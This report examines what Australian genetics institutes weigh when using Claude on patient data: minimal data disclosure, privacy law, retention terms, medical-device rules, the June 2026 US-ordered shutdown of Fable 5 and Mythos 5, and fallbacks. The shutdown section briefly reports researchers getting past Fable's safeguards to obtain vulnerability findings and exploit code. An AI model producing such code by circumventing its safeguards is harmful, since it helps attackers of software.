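Before an institute uses Claude on real patients, it has to decide how much of their data to send to Anthropic, an American company, and what it would do if Anthropic could no longer supply the model. Much of the work on a patient's genetic variants needs very little information about the patient. The risk of losing access became real in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut off its two most powerful models, though the models best suited to the Australian projects stayed available.

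### How much of a patient's data to send

In the earlier invented case of a three-year-old with an early stop signal in one gene, the laboratory wants Claude's help deciding whether that variant caused the child's illness. The laboratory could send Claude any of the following.

| What the laboratory sends | What it reveals | What Claude can do |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | The child's identity, other disease risks and facts about relatives | Little that ordinary software does not do better |
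| A shortlist of 20 variants with symptoms | Often enough to identify the child | Weigh the variants against each other |
| One variant with symptoms | Possibly the child's identity, if the variant is very rare | Draft a classification |
| A question about the gene | Almost nothing about the child | Summarise what researchers know |

Even without a name, the shortlist could identify a child because the variants on it are rare. If one person in 10,000 carries each of two unrelated variants, only about one in 100 million carries both, and Australia has about 28 million people. Someone who obtained the list would still need other data linking the child's DNA to a name, such as a relative's profile on a genealogy website.

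For this child, a question about the gene may be enough. The curator could ask whether a stop signal near the end of the gene usually disables the protein, and which symptoms doctors have reported in other patients. The curator would then compare those symptoms with the child's. This takes more staff time, and Claude could not detect a feature the curator overlooked.

Symptoms and age can identify a child even without DNA. If a disease affects one person in a million, about 28 Australians have it, and probably no more than one of them is three years old. The laboratory should leave out ages, dates and hospital names unless they affect the diagnosis.

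Agents make it harder to control what data leaves an institution. If a programmer asks Claude Code to write a program that reads a table of patients, the agent may print the first few rows to check the format, and those rows then go to Anthropic with the next request. A team can avoid this by giving the agent a table of invented patients in the same format, then running the finished program on the real table where Claude has no access. Andrews's project at ANU suits this arrangement well because much of its output is software.

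Claude Science, a research app that Anthropic released in June, lets sensitive data sets stay on a laboratory's own machines. It still sends Claude the context for each step of an analysis, according to Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*. If that context includes a patient's record, the record leaves the laboratory.

### Consent, ethics approval and privacy law

The federal Privacy Act 1988, which applies to ANU and to private medical research institutes, treats health and genetic information as sensitive. Before an organisation discloses such information overseas, it must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient will follow Australia's privacy principles. It usually remains liable if the recipient breaks them. One exception is when the patient agrees to the disclosure after a clear warning that this protection will not apply. Victoria, home to Murdoch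 Children's, and New South Wales, home to Garvan, have their own laws on sending health records out of the state.

The Act covers only information about people who are reasonably identifiable, so it does not cover a general question about a gene. It probably does cover a shortlist of a child's rare variants, even if the laboratory replaces the child's name with a code.

An institute might argue that it is only using a cloud service and has not disclosed the data. Australia's privacy regulator accepts that argument in limited circumstances, if the customer keeps effective control of the data. The argument is weaker if Anthropic can keep some of the text for review than if it deletes the text immediately.

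Research on patient data also needs approval from a human research ethics committee, and the hardest questions concern stored data. The Victorian Clinical Genetics Service reanalyses tests going back to 2019. Parents who signed a consent form that year almost certainly did not expect a language model to read their child's results. A committee can waive the need for new consent if, for example, contacting every family is impracticable, the risk is low and the privacy protections are good. A waiver would be much easier to justify for questions about single variants than for whole genomes.

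For new patients, the consent form could name the company, the country and the type of data. Some parents may agree to sending Claude one variant but not a whole genome, so the form should offer that choice. None of the partners appears to have published its consent wording or said what patient data it sends to Claude.

### Anthropic's terms on data

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on what API customers send or receive. A customer can give up this protection by turning on a data-sharing setting called Development Partner Mode, so an institute should make sure its staff leave it off.

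How long Anthropic keeps the text depends on how the customer uses Claude. The periods below come from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Use of Claude | How long Anthropic keeps the text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API request | Up to 30 days |
| Request under a zero data retention agreement | Not after Claude has answered |
| Batch of requests | 29 days |
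| Fable or Mythos models | 30 days |
| Text that safety systems flag | Up to two years |

An institute has to ask for zero data retention, and that agreement does not cover batches. In the earlier pricing example, sending questions about 10,000 variants as a batch saved USD 70, which is far too little to justify storing patient data for a month. The two-year retention period for flagged text applies even under zero data retention.

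Anthropic keeps text from the Fable and Mythos models because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company's staff cannot read this text by default, and that a log records each time an approved reviewer opens it. Anthropic has also begun introducing a system that stores the text in the customer's own cloud account.

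Anthropic stores data in the United States but may process requests in the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia, according to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* Customers can restrict processing to the United States for 10% more, as Anthropic's *Data residency* explains, but they cannot restrict it to Australia. Anthropic also offers an arrangement for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, but this arrangement excludes Claude Code and does not establish compliance with Australian law.

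The terms make the customer responsible for consent and require it to promise that it has every permission needed to submit the data. If a family sued Anthropic over data that an institute had sent, the institute would generally have to defend the company and pay any damages. This gives institutes a strong reason to send as little data as possible.

### When diagnostic software is a medical device

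Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring disease. Claude is a general-purpose model, so Anthropic does not become a device manufacturer when a doctor asks Claude about a gene. If ANU built a diagnostic program with Claude and supplied it to hospitals, ANU would probably be the manufacturer.

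A program that only looks for new links between genes and diseases is a research tool, but it stops being just that when its maker offers it for diagnosing patients. An accredited laboratory can develop a genetic test for its own use under separate rules, but these would not cover software that ANU supplied to other hospitals.

Since 2021 the TGA has exempted some clinical decision support software from registration. To qualify, the software must only support recommendations to health professionals and must not replace their judgement. It also must not directly analyse an image or signal from another medical device, and a diagnostic sequencing machine can count as one.

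Having a curator make the final decision helps the software meet the condition about judgement, but not the one about signals. An agent that summarises papers for a curator might therefore be exempt, but a program that finds variants in raw sequencing data probably would not be, even if a curator signed every report. Exempt software must still meet the TGA's basic requirements for safety and performance.

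The curator also needs enough time and evidence to disagree with the software. Under Anthropic's terms, customers decide where human review is appropriate and should not rely on Claude's factual statements without checking them independently.

A laboratory that has validated its software with one version of Claude also has to test it again with the next. Anthropic already lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the VarLitBench comparison, as deprecated, which usually means a company plans to withdraw the product. A fixed program such as ANU's avoids this retesting once it no longer needs Claude.

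### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington (7:21 am on Saturday in Canberra), the company received an export control directive from the US government. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

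Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. All its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the most suitable of them for biology at the time.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this revealed no unusual ability, since every other model the company tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

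On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported the restoration in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, although Fable's users had gone without it for nearly three weeks.

None of the Australian partners appears to have reported any disruption. Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic had set it to block almost all questions about biology, so the medical teams had little reason to depend on it. ANU's second-semester courses began almost four weeks after Fable came back.

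The order still set a worrying precedent for foreign customers. In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in America's use of export controls and said companies needed to consider checking users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could respond to a similar order by cutting off Australians but not Americans. Its commercial terms allow it to suspend service without liability when the law requires it.

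### Fallbacks and Australian-controlled AI

A project can prepare several fallbacks, which protect against different failures.

| Fallback | When it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another Claude model | Anthropic withdraws one model | Anthropic could lose permission to serve Australia at all |
| Another American company's model | Anthropic has an outage or ends its support | The same US government could restrict it |
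| An open-weight model on the institute's computers | Foreign companies or governments cut off access | It needs hardware and specialist staff, and may be less accurate |
| Talos and human curators | No language model is available | Searching the literature takes longer |

Switching between strong models doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. Claude and GPT-5.4 did about equally well with liteOdyssey's plain-text procedure for diagnosing rare diseases. MacArthur's team could prepare for a switch by keeping its instructions separate from any one company's software and testing a fallback model on a set of solved cases every few months.

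An extra three weeks would be unwelcome but tolerable for most stored cases, because Talos already takes an average of 32 days to turn new evidence into a diagnosis. A critically ill newborn cannot wait that long, so a laboratory that handles such cases needs a fallback it can start the same day.

The shutdown also strengthened the case for AI under Australian control. If an Australian organisation ran a model on computers in Australia, no American order to a supplier could switch it off, and patient data could stay in the country. The main objection is that local models cost more or perform worse.

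Training an Australian rival to Claude for these projects would cost far more than AUD 3 million, which rules it out. Running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is much cheaper. If a suitable server costs AUD 500,000, lasts four years and needs AUD 75,000 a year for electricity and support, the total is AUD 200,000 a year. At the earlier estimate of AUD 40 per patient, Claude could analyse 5,000 patients for that amount. Claude would be cheaper for a laboratory with fewer patients a year, even without free credits, but several hospitals could share a server.

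The objection about performance has to be tested task by task. DeepRare, which ranked the right disease first more often than experienced doctors did, was built around the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. A local model may therefore be good enough to suggest diagnoses, even if Claude is better at writing complex software.

Anthropic's plans for Australia would help more with privacy than with access. On 16 September Queensland's premier announced that Anthropic had signed an agreement for its first Australian data centre. The company will lease space in the Western Downs Digital Park, which should open next year, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). Anthropic had earlier said that local computing capacity was among the most consistent requests from Australian companies and government agencies.

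Institutes could satisfy privacy rules more easily if Anthropic used the centre to offer data storage and processing entirely within Australia. But the centre would not have kept Fable running for Australians in June, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

### Limits on biology requests

Anthropic enforces Fable's limits on professional biology by having a smaller AI system check each request. If the check finds a risk, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Legitimate research can look dangerous, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

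In August Anthropic reduced these switches by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. MacArthur's curators probably lose little, because they can choose an Opus model from the start when reading case reports.

The limits matter more to Powell, who wants to design treatments. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins to attach to 12 targets and that nearly 50% of the designs worked in laboratory tests. The usual rate is 10% to 15%. Attaching to a target is only the first step towards many kinds of drug, but better designs could save a laboratory a lot of testing.

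Automatic switching can also distort a comparison. If a team asks Fable to assess 1,000 genes and the filter redirects questions about 50 genes that viruses exploit, a weaker model will assess those 50. The team should record which model gave each answer or use the same Opus model throughout.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. The company enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use it, though the company said it was working to include partners abroad. No Australian recipient appears to have announced joining the verification programme. Because AI for Science covers only standard models, a partner admitted to the programme might still have to pay for Mythos separately.

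### Anthropic's interests in biology

Anthropic gains from the credits too. It says its partnerships with laboratories help it find new uses for Claude. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, wants a meaningful share of the world's life science work to run on Claude, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool*. A team that builds its software around Claude during a free award may well pay to keep using it afterwards. The credits also bring testimonials such as the Garvan interview, which helps sell Claude to other institutes.

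In June Anthropic announced it had begun its own early-stage drug discovery. Kauderer-Abrams said it would choose areas that drug companies might not find attractive, according to The Star's *Anthropic releases Claude Science for automating research*. In September the company confirmed that it runs a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) linked this work to Anthropic's aim of finding treatments for rare diseases.

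These interests overlap with those of the Australian partners. Laboratory experience could help Anthropic build better tools for the partners, but the company could also compete with scientists who have told it their plans.

The laboratory's first announced discovery soon led to a dispute over credit. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had used about 950 agents to find a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's function was unknown, but its layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a common method of genome editing. A biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

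Anthropic says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". That describes how much people helped Claude, while the biologist's objection is about who found the enzymes first. Both could be true if the two groups worked independently. Dated publications and laboratory records would be the best evidence of who was first.

Murdoch Children's could face a similar dispute if it found a drug target and Anthropic's laboratory announced the same one. The commercial terms treat the institute's prompts as confidential and limit how Anthropic may use them. Applications for credits have less protection because, under the AI for Science rules, applicants accept that Anthropic may have developed similar material and waive any claims based on the similarity. Researchers would be wise to leave the names of unpublished targets out of their applications and the interviews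 that the rules require.

### Ownership and publication

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, customers keep the rights to what they send Claude and own what it writes for them. The AI for Science rules do not give Anthropic ownership of the results. They also do not require recipients to publish, or to get Anthropic's permission before they do. The Australian institutions may have agreed to different terms, but none has published its terms.

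Owning Claude's output does not guarantee a patent. An Australian court ruled in 2022 that an AI system cannot be an inventor, so a team that develops a drug with Claude should record what its own scientists contributed. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that Claude's output infringes someone else's intellectual property, but only for "paid use", which may exclude work done with free credits.

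The terms also forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing AI models. A program that classifies genetic variants probably does not compete with Claude. The case is less clear if an institute trains its own language model on thousands of Claude's summaries and sells access to hospitals. The institute should get Anthropic's written agreement before starting such a project.

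Researchers are free to publish results showing that Claude failed, but a team that hopes for more credits has a reason to emphasise Claude's successes. The team could guard against this by choosing its measures before the work begins and asking someone without credits to analyse the results. It should also declare the credits as a competing interest in its papers and name the exact version of Claude, so that others can repeat the tests before Anthropic withdraws that version.
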